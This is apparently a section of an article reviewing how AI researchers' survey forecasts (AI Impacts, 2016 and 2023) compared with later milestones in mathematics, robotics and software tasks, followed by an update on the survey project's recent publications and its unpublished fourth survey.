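The forecasts about mathematics were much too late. In 2016, respondents expected AI to match the best contestants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for students, in about 2050, and to routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals in about 2059. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Both were known problems, and the theorem milestone also required AI to choose what to prove, but they are far harder than anything in the Putnam competition.

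The order of events also surprised researchers. In 2023 they still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem.

Other forecasts were too early. In 2016, respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee by about 2022. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results, and 15 had moved later in the newer surveys.

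It is too early to judge the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2025. Machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people, but events with a 10 per cent chance usually don't happen, so the forecast has not failed. The 2047 date from the 2023 survey predates the last three years of advances, so it is not a reliable guide to what researchers believe now.

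Newer forecasts may also underestimate the pace of progress. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2028. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily 80 per cent of the time.

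Researchers may also have become more cautious about the speed of AI progress. In 2023, 35 per cent of those asked said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the wording may explain part of the rise.

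### Recent activity

AI Impacts has published little since the end of 2024. In autumn 2024 it announced the winners of an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, and described a small survey of how about 500 people reacted to an argument that AI is risky. Adamczewski's reanalysis followed in December.

In October 2025 the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Grace posted her replies to critics. As of May 2026, the AI Impacts blog had no newer posts.

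The most important unfinished work is a fourth survey, which Grace's team ran in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared on the blog by May 2026. They would show whether the sharp shift of 2023 continued, although respondents answered before most of the advances described above.

The project does not appear to have closed, given its move to MIRI and the funding recommended for it in 2026.
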